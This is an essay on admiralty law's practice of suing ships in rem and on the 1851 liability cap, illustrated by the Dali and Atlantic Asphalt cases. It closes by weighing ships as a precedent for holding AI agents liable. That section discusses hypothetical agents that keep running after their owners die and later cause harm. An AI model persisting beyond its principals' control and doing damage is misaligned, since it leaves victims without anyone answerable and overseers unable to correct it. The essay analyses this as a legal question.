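# Ships as Defendants: Admiralty's In Rem Personification as a Precedent for AI Liability

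## How admiralty law sues a ship, and how Holmes explained it

Writers on the legal status of artificial intelligence (AI) cite ships because admiralty law, the law of shipping and of accidents at sea, lets an injured party sue a ship, even though nobody thinks a ship has a mind. An ordinary lawsuit, called an action in personam, is brought against a person or a company, and a plaintiff who wins can collect from anything the defendant owns. An action in rem is brought against a thing, which in admiralty is usually a ship. The plaintiff names the ship as the defendant and, after winning, collects from the ship or from security that stands in for it. The owner may come to court to defend the ship, and usually does to avoid losing it.

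Lawyers disagree about what such a suit is. Under the personification theory, the ship itself is the wrongdoer and the defendant, and has its own liabilities. Under the procedural theory, suing the ship is a way to make its owner appear and give security, and naming the ship is a formality. The choice of theory often doesn't affect who gets paid, but it matters when the owner has done nothing wrong, because then the owner has no liability for the suit to enforce.

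### From collision to sale

On 13 November 2026 the tanker Atlantic Asphalt apparently lost its steering on the Mississippi and struck the American Heritage, a river cruise ship docked in New Orleans. The cruise ship rolled onto its side and 32 people went to hospital, but everyone survived. The port authority sued within hours over at least $1 million of damage to its terminal, according to Collins (2026), in *New Orleans port sues to get control of tanker*, an Associated Press report. The tanker flew the flag of the Marshall Islands, and its owner, Nave Shipping SA, is a Liberian-registered subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned shipbuilder. A port that had to pursue that owner through foreign courts might wait a long time for its money, but the tanker was still in the river, within reach of a local court.

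A maritime lien attaches to a ship the moment it does damage through the fault of whoever is running it. Nobody has to register the lien, and it follows the ship to a new owner. If Nave Shipping had sold the tanker the next morning to a buyer who knew nothing of the accident, the port could still have enforced its lien against the ship. Unpaid crew wages, salvage (the rescue of a ship in danger) and, in the United States, unpaid bills for fuel and repairs also create maritime liens.

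The lien is only a claim until a court enforces it, and enforcement starts with arrest, the seizure of the ship by court order. Under Rule C of the *Supplemental Rules for Certain Admiralty and Maritime Claims*, as printed in the U.S. Reports, a judge reads the complaint and its supporting papers and authorises a warrant if the conditions for an action in rem appear to exist. The judge does not decide fault at this stage. A federal marshal then serves the warrant, takes custody of the ship and may put guards on board. Under the local rules of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, for example, nobody may move the ship, repair it or handle its cargo without a court order.

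The reported details of the Atlantic Asphalt's seizure fit an in rem arrest much better than the other powers some press accounts suggest. Collins wrote that the port had sued so that federal investigators could seize the tanker. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* (2026) called the hold a "detention", a word also used when a coast guard holds an unsafe ship. But the port asked the judge to seize the tanker and sell it to pay for repairs, as CBS News reported in *Port of New Orleans sues tanker that hit riverboat cruise* (2026). The port sued the ship as well as the owner and the manager, according to News Made Clear's *New Orleans port sues tanker owner over cruise ship collision* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. Revell's *Costly legal battle to play out after incident in New Orleans port* (2026) reported that the court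 ordered the arrest to last until insurers posted a bond. A bond does not lift a safety detention, which normally ends when the owner fixes the defect.

American courts have one other civil power that looks similar, attachment under Rule B. Seward & Kissel's *Maritime Attachment and Vessel Arrest in the US*, a law firm's guide, distinguishes it from arrest on a maritime lien. In an attachment, the owner is the defendant, and the plaintiff takes the owner's property, such as a ship, as security for the claim. The port named the ship as the defendant, so the tanker was almost certainly under arrest in rem, though none of these reports used that term.

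Most owners get an arrested ship back quickly by giving security, either a bond or an insurer's written promise to pay. The security takes the ship's place in the lawsuit, which continues after the ship sails. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, under American rules the court sets one that covers the claim with interest and costs, up to the ship's value or twice the claim, whichever is smaller. The Atlantic Asphalt was not released so quickly. Its lawyers argued that it had been in good order and that the steering had failed "sudden and without warning". On 23 November Judge Wendy Vitter refused to release it, The Maritime Executive reported. By then the accident had led to 13 lawsuits, eight in federal court and five in local court, and the plaintiffs included injured passengers and police officers.

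If nobody posts security, the case moves towards a sale. The federal rules, in the 2009 text reproduced in UK P&I Club's *Arrest of ships in USA*, give the owner 14 days to free the ship before the plaintiff must announce the arrest in a newspaper. The notice matters to anyone else with a claim on the ship, because the buyer at a judicial sale takes the ship free of every earlier lien, and those claims must be made against the sale money instead. The court pays that money out by rank. In American practice the costs of keeping the ship under arrest come first. Crew wages, salvage and claims for injury or collision damage generally rank ahead of the mortgage, and many suppliers' claims rank below it. Between two liens of the same kind, the later one is usually paid first, which is the reverse of the rule on land. The traditional reason is that the later creditor kept the ship going for everybody's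 benefit, a reason that fits salvors better than collision victims.

IRMI's *A Vessel Doesn't Have to Be a Criminal to Be Arrested*, an insurance-industry guide, explains that security or a marshal's sale discharges the lien even when it falls short of the claim, so plaintiffs add an action in personam to pursue the defendant for the rest. The port's suit combined both actions, as did an earlier case in the same court, the Eastern District of Louisiana. In *Champagne et al v. Uncle John M/V et al* (2021), a couple whose waterfront property a vessel had damaged sued the owner in personam and the Uncle John in rem.

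### The innocent owner

Adding a claim in personam helps only if the owner is personally liable, and sometimes the owner is not. The US Supreme Court decided such a case in The China (1868). The steamship China had collided with the brig Kentucky off New York through the fault of the local pilot directing her. Ordinarily an employer is liable for an employee's negligence because the employee is the employer's agent, but state law required the ship to take a licensed pilot, so the China's owners had not freely chosen this man. The Court held the ship liable anyway, reasoning that a collision creates a lien on the ship that does the wrong, and that this rule of maritime law does not depend on the law of master and servant. It also reasoned that if victims could sue only the pilot, he often could not pay them.

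In Homer Ramsdell Transportation Co. v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique (1901), the plaintiff sued the shipowner in personam for harm that a compulsory pilot had caused. The Court held that the owner was not liable because the pilot was not its servant, but it did not overrule The China. The victim of a compulsory pilot could therefore recover up to the value of the ship by suing the ship, but could recover nothing from the owner if the ship sank or stayed away from any port where a marshal could seize it. Those two results are hard to explain under the procedural theory. If a suit against the ship were only a way of bringing the owner into court, the suit in The China should have failed as soon as the owner showed that it owed nothing.

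### Holmes and the guilty ship

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who later sat on the Supreme Court, explained this oddity as a relic of an older belief. In *Early Forms of Liability* (1881), the first lecture of his book *The Common Law*, he described a pattern he saw throughout legal history. A belief gives rise to a rule, the belief dies out but the rule survives, and "ingenious minds" then invent a sensible policy to account for it. He thought the liability of ships was the most remarkable example.

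The dead belief, in Holmes's account, was that a thing that does harm deserves vengeance. Exodus commands the stoning of an ox that gores someone to death. The Athenians threw stones and pieces of steel that had killed a man beyond their borders. In early Rome, when a slave or an animal did damage, the owner had to hand over the offender or pay. Holmes stressed two details of the Roman rule. First, the injured party sued whoever owned the slave or animal at the time of the suit, not whoever had failed to control it at the time of the harm, so liability cannot have rested on the owner's carelessness. Second, payment began as a way to avoid the surrender. Later Roman jurists read the right of surrender as a limit on what an owner owed, but Holmes said this "puts the cart before the horse", because the owner originally owed only the slave or animal itself.

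England kept a version of this until the nineteenth century in the deodand, an object that its owner forfeited to the Crown because it had caused a death. If one man killed another with a borrowed sword, the sword was forfeit, even if its owner was blameless. If a horse struck a man and the owner sold it before the man died, the buyer had to forfeit the horse. A judge of Edward I's time held that a cart or a falling house was deodand when "the thing in motion" caused the death. Holmes remarked that motion seemed to give the object life, and that nothing inanimate seemed more alive than a ship. When a man fell from a ship into fresh water and drowned, the old law treated the ship's motion as the cause and the ship was forfeit. When the death happened at sea, the forfeiture went to the admiral through the admiral's own court, and Holmes used this to connect the deodand to admiralty law.

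Holmes then described a collision between two ships, the Ticonderoga and the Melampus, caused by the fault of the Ticonderoga alone. The Ticonderoga is on lease, the lessee has put his own captain aboard, and the owner has no control over the ship. Under ordinary principles the owner is not liable, yet the Melampus has a lien on the Ticonderoga, and any admiralty court that can reach the ship may have it arrested and sold. Holmes compared this to a stable-keeper who hires out a horse and wagon to a customer who then runs somebody down, where no one would think of seizing the horse and wagon. He added that American law also made the ship liable for the fault of a compulsory pilot, although the common law would not have held the owner liable.

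Holmes himself thought the idea of a guilty ship was a fallacy. An uneducated man, he wrote, might hear the words "She did it and she ought to pay for it" and not notice that a ship is only property, so making it pay means selling one person's property to pay for another person's wrong. But it struck Holmes that great judges had talked in the same way. Chief Justice John Marshall had described a proceeding against a vessel "for an offence committed by the vessel". He granted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence", but reasoned that the crew animate the ship and she acts through her master. Justice Joseph Story quoted this with approval, along with another opinion that treated the thing as the offender. Holmes observed that both judges thought it reasonable to treat the vessel as an offending thing, rather than simply saying that policy required the sacrifice of an innocent owner.

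Holmes fairly stated the policy reason for suing the ship. A ship is often the only security a citizen can get against a foreign owner, and it is easier to seize the ship at home than to send the citizen abroad to sue in strange courts. The port of New Orleans is in exactly this position. Holmes allowed that some such thought had "helped to keep the practice alive", but he placed its historical foundation in vengeance.

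Holmes also drew evidence from the limit on an owner's liability. In medieval maritime law, he argued, the ship was "not only the source, but the limit, of liability", so an owner whose captain had done wrong could give up the ship and the freight it had earned and owe nothing more. Congress borrowed that rule in its 1851 act on shipowners' liability. Under ordinary agency law, the owner would have owed the whole loss. Holmes thought the two oddities explained each other, because a ship that is itself the debtor can owe when its owner does not, and its debt ends when it is lost. He found the same logic in sailors' wages. The crew of a lost ship traditionally lost their pay but kept their lien on any part of the wreck that came ashore.

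The argument is elegant, but some of its steps are weak. The passages from Marshall and Story concern forfeitures, in which the government confiscates a ship for breaking the law, and they do not show how either judge would have explained a private claim for damage. Holmes said only that it "seems most likely" that the principle was the same. Maritime liens also differ from deodands in that they pay the victim, while deodands went to the Crown. Not all the old lawyers Holmes quoted thought that things could be guilty. According to a Scottish law book, a mill whose wheel had killed a man was not forfeited, because a dead thing can commit no felony, and the Romans handed over the ox that pulled the wagon but kept the wagon. Holmes also acknowledged that he could not find an authority from Henry VI's reign that lawyers under James I had cited for suing the ship and not the party.

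Holmes returned to the subject as a judge in The Western Maid (1922), four decades after he had explained how judges came to talk of guilty ships. The case arose from collisions involving ships in the service of the United States, which nobody could then sue without its consent. The claimants argued that a lien had attached to each ship at the moment of collision and became enforceable once the ship left public service. Writing for the Court, Holmes rejected this argument. He reasoned that the ship's personality was a fiction created by the law, and that it would be strange if the law had created it to impose a liability the government had never accepted.

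### The rival history, and two legal systems

Holmes knew of another explanation for the old rules, that they grew out of seizing the offending thing as security for compensation, but he dismissed it in a few lines. He said the earliest cases were about revenge, because people stoned the ox and chopped up the tree, which they would not have done to something held as security. This is persuasive for oxen and trees but less so for ships, because the admiralty court had its own history, and much of the evidence for it was published only after he wrote. In the 1890s the historian Reginald Marsden published early records of the English court. They show its officers arresting a defendant or his goods to make him come to court and give bail. If the aim had been to punish the offending ship, arresting a merchant's unrelated goods would not have achieved it. On this account, the action in rem is what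 remained after the court stopped arresting people. The 1907 volume of *Halsbury's Laws of England*, the standard encyclopedia of English law, gave this explanation in preference to the personified ship.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, drew the practical conclusion in 1997 in The Indian Grace (No 2). A fire had broken out on a ship carrying munitions to India. The Indian government sued the shipowner in India over a few missing shells and won a small sum, then brought an action in rem in England for the damage to the rest of the cargo. An English statute bars a second suit on the same claim between the same parties. The government argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in India and was suing a ship in England. The Lords disagreed, and Lord Steyn held that the owner is a party to an action in rem from the moment the court acquires jurisdiction.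 Treating the ship as the defendant had been a useful fiction when the admiralty court was defending its jurisdiction against the common-law courts, but English law had since discarded it.

This did not resolve everything. English law still lets a maritime lien follow a ship to an innocent buyer, as the Privy Council held in The Bold Buccleugh (1851). If the real defendant is the owner, it is hard to see why that buyer should owe anything.

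American courts kept treating ships as defendants even as judges criticized the idea. Learned Hand, an influential federal appeals judge in New York, regarded it as a relic of animism, the belief that objects have spirits. The Supreme Court repeated such criticism in Continental Grain Co. v. The Barge FBL-585 (1960). A barge carrying cargo had sunk at Memphis, and the cargo's owner sued in New Orleans, against the barge company in personam and the barge in rem. The company asked to move the case to Memphis, under a statute that allowed transfer only to a court where the plaintiff could have sued in the first place. The cargo owner answered that it could not have sued the barge in Memphis, because by then the barge was in New Orleans. The Court allowed the transfer without overruling The China. It thought the harshest criticism of the fiction perhaps went too far, since there had once been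 good reasons for it, but it would not let a fiction about who the defendant was defeat a statute meant to save people trouble and expense.

The best modern case for the American position rests on efficiency rather than guilt. Davies (2000), in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*, considered bills of lading, the documents that record a cargo and the terms of its carriage. Someone other than the shipowner often issues them, typically a company that has chartered the ship. American law treats a ship that has finished loading as having ratified the bills for its cargo, so the cargo's owner can sue the ship in rem for breach of a contract that the shipowner never made. Davies argued that this rule, which critics find absurd, is efficient because it puts the liability on those best able to work out who should finally bear it, and that it suits an industry in which the company that owns a ship often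 doesn't run the ship's business. Holmes anticipated part of this argument when he noted that owners can calculate the risk and allow for it when they let their ships. He also predicted that lawyers would go on finding new reasons for the old rule. Davies's argument depends on shipowners and charterers being able to settle the loss between themselves afterwards by contract, and he made it only for bills of lading.

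## The owner's liability cap under the 1851 Act

A judgment in rem reaches only the ship or the security that replaced it. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 can cap the owner's personal debt, which would otherwise be unlimited. Suppose a captain's carelessness causes an accident that does $50 million of damage and leaves the ship worth $10 million. The victims can have the ship sold and collect $10 million, even if the owner is not personally liable. If the owner is liable, they can also sue it in personam and seek the other $40 million from its bank accounts and other ships. The Act lets the owner avoid paying that $40 million if it had no part in the captain's mistake.

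Holmes traced both rules to the surrender of the offending thing, but Congress had commercial reasons for passing the Act. In January 1840 the steamboat Lexington burned in Long Island Sound, killing nearly everyone aboard, and a Boston bank lost a shipment of coin. In New Jersey Steam Navigation Co. v. Merchants' Bank (1848), the Supreme Court held the steamboat company liable for the bank's loss. The ruling showed American shipowners that one accident might cost them more than they had invested in the ship. Parliament had capped the liability of their British competitors since 1734. *The Infamous “Titanic” Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel 2025), a briefing published by the US International Trade Commission, quotes an 1850 House report, according to which the bill was meant to bring more American ships into world trade and "to prevent discouragement to merchants".

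### The formula and the procedure

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Exoneration and Limitation of Liability* (2022), limits the owner's liability to "the value of the vessel and pending freight". Freight here means the money the ship earns from the voyage, not the cargo. Courts value the ship after the accident, so greater damage lowers the cap. When the Titanic sank in 1912, little remained except some lifeboats, and their value plus the fares and freight for the voyage came to about $92,000. Claims totaled $16 million, and the owners eventually paid $664,000, about four cents on the dollar. Patel counts this among the cases in which owners proved they were not involved in the fault, but the claimants settled before any court decided that question.

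In 1935 Congress added a supplement for injury and death claims. If the share of the fund available for those claims is less than $420 per ton of the ship's tonnage, the owner must raise it to that amount, and only those claimants can draw on the extra money. The $420 figure dates from 1984 and has since lost about two-thirds of its value to inflation. The supplement does not apply to tankers, tugs, barges, fishing boats or yachts. The owners of the Atlantic Asphalt have also sought to limit their liability, and because that ship is a tanker, the people hurt on the American Heritage would get no supplement.

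When the fund is too small, claimants share it in proportion to their losses. Crew wages fall outside the cap. Witherington notes in *The Bridge is Falling* that claims under the Oil Pollution Act, which has its own limits, also fall outside it. A captain who owns a share of the ship remains fully liable for his own mistakes as captain.

An owner who wants the cap must file in federal court within six months of receiving a written claim. The owner deposits the value of the ship and its freight, gives security for that amount, or hands the ship to a trustee. Every other suit against the owner over the accident must then stop, and the claimants bring their claims to that court. The halt also covers the owner's property, so it stops any separate action in rem against the ship.

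Claimants then have to prove that negligence, or a ship unfit for its voyage, caused the accident. If they fail, the owner owes nothing. If they succeed, the owner keeps the cap only by proving that the fault occurred without its "privity or knowledge". Otherwise, the owner owes the full loss.

A company knows things only through its people, so courts must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. According to *Without Limits?*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, they look to officers, managing agents and supervising employees, including those ashore. An ordinary sailor's carelessness does not count. For injury and death claims, the Act also treats the owner as knowing whatever the captain or the owner's superintendent knew by the start of the voyage.

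Courts generally expect owners to show that they hired a competent crew and fixed any defects that reasonable diligence would have found, but they do not expect perfection. Patel describes a case in which a fishing vessel hit an oil platform while a faulty refrigeration system distracted its crew. The owner, Omega Protein, could have written better procedures for avoiding collisions, but the trial court found that the crew's navigation mistake caused the accident. It let the owner keep the cap, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2008.

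### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Six days later its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, petitioned to limit their liability. They also moved for an order restraining other suits, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor.

The Dali's owner and manager put the cap at $43.7 million. The ship had been worth about $90 million before the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Allows Dali Manager’s Bid to Limit Liability for Baltimore Bridge Collapse*. *The Baltimore bridge collapse*, an analysis by the law firm Browne Jacobson, estimates that total claims exceeded $5 billion. On these figures, claimants would have received less than one cent on the dollar under the cap, and less than two even if the cap had equaled the ship's value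 before the crash. The Dali's tonnage is about 95,000, so the supplement would have guaranteed roughly $40 million for the dead workers' families and the injured.

Federal accident investigators traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire, a defect that a distant owner might easily not know about. Maryland argued, however, that the power problems had appeared before the ship left its berth and that proper management would have corrected them. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Synergy and its technical superintendent. According to AP (2026), they allege that the company deliberately used an unsuitable fuel pump and made false statements about it to investigators. Synergy denies the charges, and Grace Ocean has not been charged. Baltimore's lawyers contend that a conviction would "conclusively demonstrate" that neither company can use the cap, according to The Maritime Executive's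 *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026). Their argument is stronger against Synergy than against Grace Ocean, because a verdict against the manager might not settle what Grace Ocean itself knew.

It was also unclear whether Synergy could use the Act. The Act protects owners, and it treats as an owner any charterer that mans, supplies and navigates the ship at its own expense or by its own arrangements. Maryland and the families asked Judge James Bredar to dismiss Synergy's petition, arguing that the manager had not employed the crew and had no financial exposure to claims. Synergy replied that Grace Ocean relied on it for daily control of the ship and had included it in the ship's insurance. In January 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the petition because these facts were in dispute and needed a trial, but he did not grant Synergy the cap. To count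 as an owner, Synergy had to show that it ran the ship closely, but to keep the cap it then had to show that its managers were not involved in whatever was wrong with the ship.

The judge planned to try the cap first, without a jury, starting on 1 June 2026. Maryland, the largest claimant, settled before then for $2.25 billion, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The companies also settled with the federal government for $102 million and with the bridge's insurer for $350 million. These three settlements total more than 60 times the proposed cap, not counting the undisclosed payments to the families.

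Defendants confident of winning the cap would hardly have paid that much. Maryland said it had considered the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, which Witherington presumes came to $3.1 billion. The insurance probably affected the settlement amount more than the ship's value did. Browne Jacobson calls the Act "a powerful negotiating lever", and it may well have reduced what the claimants accepted, but the size of any reduction is unknown.

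The families settled in the week before the trial. On 1 June Judge Bredar postponed it indefinitely, saying he was "highly frustrated" at the timing. By then the companies had disposed of all but 11 of the 54 original claims, and most of the remaining claimants had lost business but no property. Claims Journal's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of All Economic Loss Claims* (2026) describes the companies' motion to dismiss, which relied on Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint (1927) rather than on the Act. In Robins, the Supreme Court barred recovery for purely economic losses caused by negligent damage to somebody else's property.

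On 25 August the judge largely agreed and dismissed claims by dockworkers, a sugar refiner, a terminal operator and others, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists the claims that remain: Baltimore's for a damaged water main, Baltimore County's for its waterways and shoreline, and four cargo claims. The cap became irrelevant to the claimants whose claims were dismissed, since they would recover nothing from the companies even without it.

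By early December 2026 Judge Bredar had apparently still not ruled on the cap, and with so few claims left he may never need to. Part of the dispute now concerns the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the investigators found partly at fault and which Maryland intends to pursue. The Act protects only owners, so Hyundai cannot use the cap. The Dali's owner and manager also sued Hyundai, but a judge dismissed their case, as WTOP News' *Judge dismisses Dali owner’s lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse* (2026) reported. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* covers their appeal.

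### Reform, insurance and the international alternative

Congress last changed the Act after a fire on the Conception, a dive boat that burned off California in September 2019, killing 34 people. Within days its owners asked a court to limit their liability to zero, because the boat was a total loss. In 2022 Congress excluded many small passenger vessels from the cap but kept it for larger ships. The exclusion covers boats carrying up to 49 passengers on overnight domestic trips or up to 150 on other trips, and wooden vessels built before March 1996 that carry at least one paying passenger.

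Other proposals would enlarge the fund. A House bill of August 2024, written in response to the Dali accident, would raise the cap only for foreign ships, to as much as ten times the value of the vessel and cargo. Witherington would replace ship value with a fixed sum per ton, using the $3,000 rate that the Oil Pollution Act applies to some tankers. He multiplies that rate by 195,000 metric tons, an estimate of the Dali's loaded weight, to get a fund of $585 million. But the Oil Pollution Act uses gross tons, which measure a ship's internal volume. The Dali measures about 95,000 gross tons, so the fund would be about $285 million.

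Many other maritime countries already use tonnage to set the cap. The 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC) and its 1996 protocol set caps that rise with a ship's gross tonnage, whatever its condition after the accident. The caps are in special drawing rights, a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. The United States has not joined. Under the protocol's limits in force since 2015, a ship of the Dali's size would have a cap of roughly $180 million, with about $120 million of that reserved for deaths and injuries.

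| Rule | Approximate cap for the Dali | Cents per dollar of $5 billion in claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 Act, basic fund | $44 million | 0.9 |
| 1851 Act with the full injury and death supplement | $84 million | 1.7 |
| LLMC, 1996 protocol | $180 million | 3.6 |
| Witherington's proposal, using gross tons | $285 million | 5.7 |
| 2024 bill, at ten times ship value, ignoring cargo | $437 million | 8.7 |

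None of these would come close to covering the loss. The tonnage rules help victims most when the ship sinks or was already nearly worthless, because they still produce a fund.

Some critics would abolish the Act. They argue that it protected investors when insurance against a disaster was hard to get, and that investors can now insure easily. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the House of Representatives passed a bill to repeal the Act, but the Senate did not.

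The case for keeping a cap, according to Squire Patton Boggs, is that it limits exposure on ordinary claims, gives insurers a baseline for setting their rates and influences the price of shipping goods. Congress originally wanted to encourage investment in ships, and the firm points out that the federal government is again trying to rebuild the American shipping industry. These reasons support having some predictable limit, but they don't explain why it should depend on what a wreck is worth. The cap on the Dali was a small fraction of the cover that Witherington presumes its insurers provided.

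The LLMC's drafters reasoned that insurers could support higher limits if claimants could hardly ever break them, so they rejected a test that would have removed the cap for an owner's simple negligence. A claimant must instead prove that the owner personally meant to cause such a loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that it would probably result.

The collision between the Solong and the Stena Immaculate shows how hard that is. On 10 March 2025 the Solong, a small container ship, sailed at full speed into the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the English coast with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The tanker had been visible on the Solong's radar for over half an hour, but the Solong's captain, who was alone on the bridge, neither steered away nor slowed down. One of his crew died, and a jury later convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter.

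The tanker's side argued that someone in the management of the company that owned the Solong must have known how dangerously its captain ran the ship. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the English admiralty judge, Baker (2026), called this speculation. He rejected the argument without a trial, refused to let the tanker's side search the owner's records for evidence first, and granted the cap. He accepted one of their points, that to break the cap they need only show that the owner foresaw the type of loss, not the collision with that particular tanker. But counsel could find only one English case in which a claimant had broken the convention's cap, and there the owner had arranged for the ship to be sunk.

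To cap their liability in an American court, the Solong's owners would have had to prove that their managers did not know of the faults that caused the collision. The Dali's owner and manager faced the same burden of proof, which gave Maryland an advantage. Its $2.25 billion settlement is many times larger than the fund the LLMC would have provided. The convention's cap is higher than the 1851 Act's, but Maryland would probably have recovered far less under the convention.

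## The argument from ships to AI legal status

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents can already trade, publish and send money, and someone harmed by an agent may struggle to find anyone to sue. Some writers think admiralty law solved a similar problem long ago. A plaintiff can sue a ship even though it has no mind, and courts allow this because the ship is often within reach when its owner is not. These writers argue that when an AI agent's owner is unknown or out of reach, the law could make the agent answerable in a similar way, without first deciding whether it is conscious.

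It is hard to dispute that the law could hold AI agents liable as it does ships, because a legislature can attach liability to almost anything. But the ship precedent gives lawmakers a reason to do so only if AI agents resemble ships closely enough.

### The agent that outlives its owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, give the fullest version of the argument in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it causes harm, and a court can find no person responsible. In another example, volunteers around the world have written the agent's open-source code, so it is hard to blame any one of them. They also consider ownerless agents that aren't criminal. People might come to trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using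 it after its owner has gone, until the agent or the world around it changes and its decisions start doing damage.

They argue that admiralty law met this difficulty by treating the ship as a person, so that victims always had a defendant whom a court could punish. The practice was "not born from belief that the vessel is conscious, but from necessity". A court could likewise enter judgment against an AI agent and take its money or seize its software.

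This proposal rests on a theory of personhood. The political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom had shown that property is a bundle of separate rights, so a villager might have the right to farm a plot but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues say the same of personhood. An adult human has a large bundle of rights and duties, and a legislature could give an agent only a few of them, such as a duty to pay compensation without a right to vote. They contrast the ship with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The river's status consists mainly of duties that people owe to it. Leibo and colleagues think an ownerless agent that causes harm needs a status like the ship's, which consists of duties the ship owes to others.

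But some of the bundles they design contain much more than a ship has. Their "Chartered Autonomous Entity" would have the right to exist indefinitely, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, maintain itself and avoid harming the wider system. A temporary version would have to delete itself under set conditions. A ship cannot own property or make contracts, its owner may scrap it, and if another vessel damages it, the owner sues and keeps the money. The ship is therefore a precedent only for the liability in these proposals, and the corporation, which has human directors, is a better precedent for the rights.

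Leibo and colleagues cite the maritime-law scholar William Tetley for their account of ships rather than Holmes, who traced the practice to vengeance and would have disputed the word "necessity". The rule's origin hardly matters if the only question is whether the rule works today. It matters more to anyone who says lawyers devised the practice of treating ships as defendants to deal with absent owners, because Holmes thought it began for a different reason. The early court records that Marsden published support Leibo and colleagues better than anything in Holmes, because they show officers seizing goods to make a defendant appear.

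The comparison is weaker in two other ways. A ship's owner may be far away but almost always exists, and the threat of losing the ship usually brings the owner or an insurer to court. If an agent has no owner, seizing it pressures nobody. A ship's liability for a collision normally depends on somebody's mistake, such as the pilot's in The China. When an agent acts alone, there may be no careless human. A court would then need a standard for judging what the agent did, and the old collision cases don't provide one.

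### Earlier uses of the ship

Before Leibo and colleagues, writers on AI mostly used the ship as one item in a list. Chopra and White wanted to show that a legal person, meaning something the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, need not be human. They gave the corporation as the obvious example, then the ship, along with temples, idols, spirits and the dead. They attributed the ship's personality to English admiralty law, but the House of Lords had already rejected that view in The Indian Grace (No 2), so American law would have supported their point better.

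According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Gellers noted in 2020 that the United States had some precedent for the legal personhood of corporations and ships. He also pointed to the Old Testament and to Greek, Roman and Germanic law, which had imposed liability on ships, slaves and animals that otherwise had no legal standing. Holmes had used much of the same material to show that the liability of ships was a relic. The examples prove that legal systems can put liability on almost anything, but they make a poor case for doing so, since they include the stoning of an ox.

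The practical reason, which Holmes ranked second, has become the popular explanation. *unexpected things that are people*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, tells general readers that the ship itself pays because its owner may be far away.

### Whether a ship is a legal person

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reject the assumption all of these writers share, that a ship is, at least for some purposes, a legal person. They explain that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and that a ship is an object. In their view, a suit in rem gives a court power over an object so that the court can settle the claims of everyone with an interest in it, including people who are absent or unknown, but does not give the object any standing. They point to United States v. 422 Casks of Wine (1828)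 and to a 1941 case against a consignment of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", which nobody regards as a person just because it was the named defendant.

This is a form of the procedural theory, and The China is as hard to reconcile with it as with the others. When the government seizes wine, the court only has to decide who gets the wine. Making a ship pay when its owner owes nothing does more than decide who gets the ship. An American ship can therefore owe a debt that no person or company owes. Such a ship just about qualifies as a legal person if having a duty is enough, but not if a legal person must also have rights.

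Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as objects and trace any harm back to their makers, owners or users. They tentatively favor giving hypothetical future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities the same kind of legal recognition as human beings, with basic rights that a government cannot simply withdraw. They reject the idea that corporate personhood would be a first step towards this, because a corporation never becomes a natural person however many rights it gains. On their view, then, a law that let people sue AI agents as they sue ships would bring the agents no closer to human rights, which ought to reassure anyone who fears that it would.

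Alexander and colleagues disagree with Leibo and colleagues about whether a legal status can stay partial. They think mixed statuses make the law incoherent, and their main example is slavery, under which the law treated people as persons in some respects and as property in others. But enslaved people had interests that the law was denying, and a ship has none. American courts have treated ships as defendants for about two centuries, and the worst results have been complaints from judges and occasional confusion over where to hold a trial. A narrow liability for AI agents without interests could probably last just as long. If some agents turn out to have interests, the comparison with slavery becomes more worrying.

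*The Sea Corporation* (Anderson 2023) takes the ship's personality more seriously and explains it as business law. Before incorporation was widely available, investors often owned merchant ships jointly. Over several centuries, maritime law gave these ventures most of the features of a modern company. Investors could sell their shares, managers ran the business, and investors' losses were limited. The maritime lien also produced entity shielding, which gives a business's creditors a claim on its assets ahead of its owners' personal creditors. Anderson finds no evidence that the corporation descended from the ship. He thinks the two developed the same features separately because those features solve the same economic problems.

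That answers Holmes better than a new policy reason for an old rule would, because he expected lawyers to keep inventing such reasons. A feature that appears twice is less likely to be a mere relic. But ships and companies served many of the same merchants, so their histories are not fully independent.

Anderson prefers the ship to the corporation in the order in which claimants are paid. When a company goes bankrupt, the people it has injured usually wait behind the secured lenders and share what remains with unpaid suppliers. Unlike the injured people, the lenders and suppliers chose to deal with the company and could have asked for better terms. Admiralty law generally puts crew members and accident victims ahead of creditors who made contracts. If an AI agent had money of its own, the same ranking would put the people it harmed ahead of the firms that lent it money or rented it computers.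 Those firms would then have a reason to check an agent before doing business with it.

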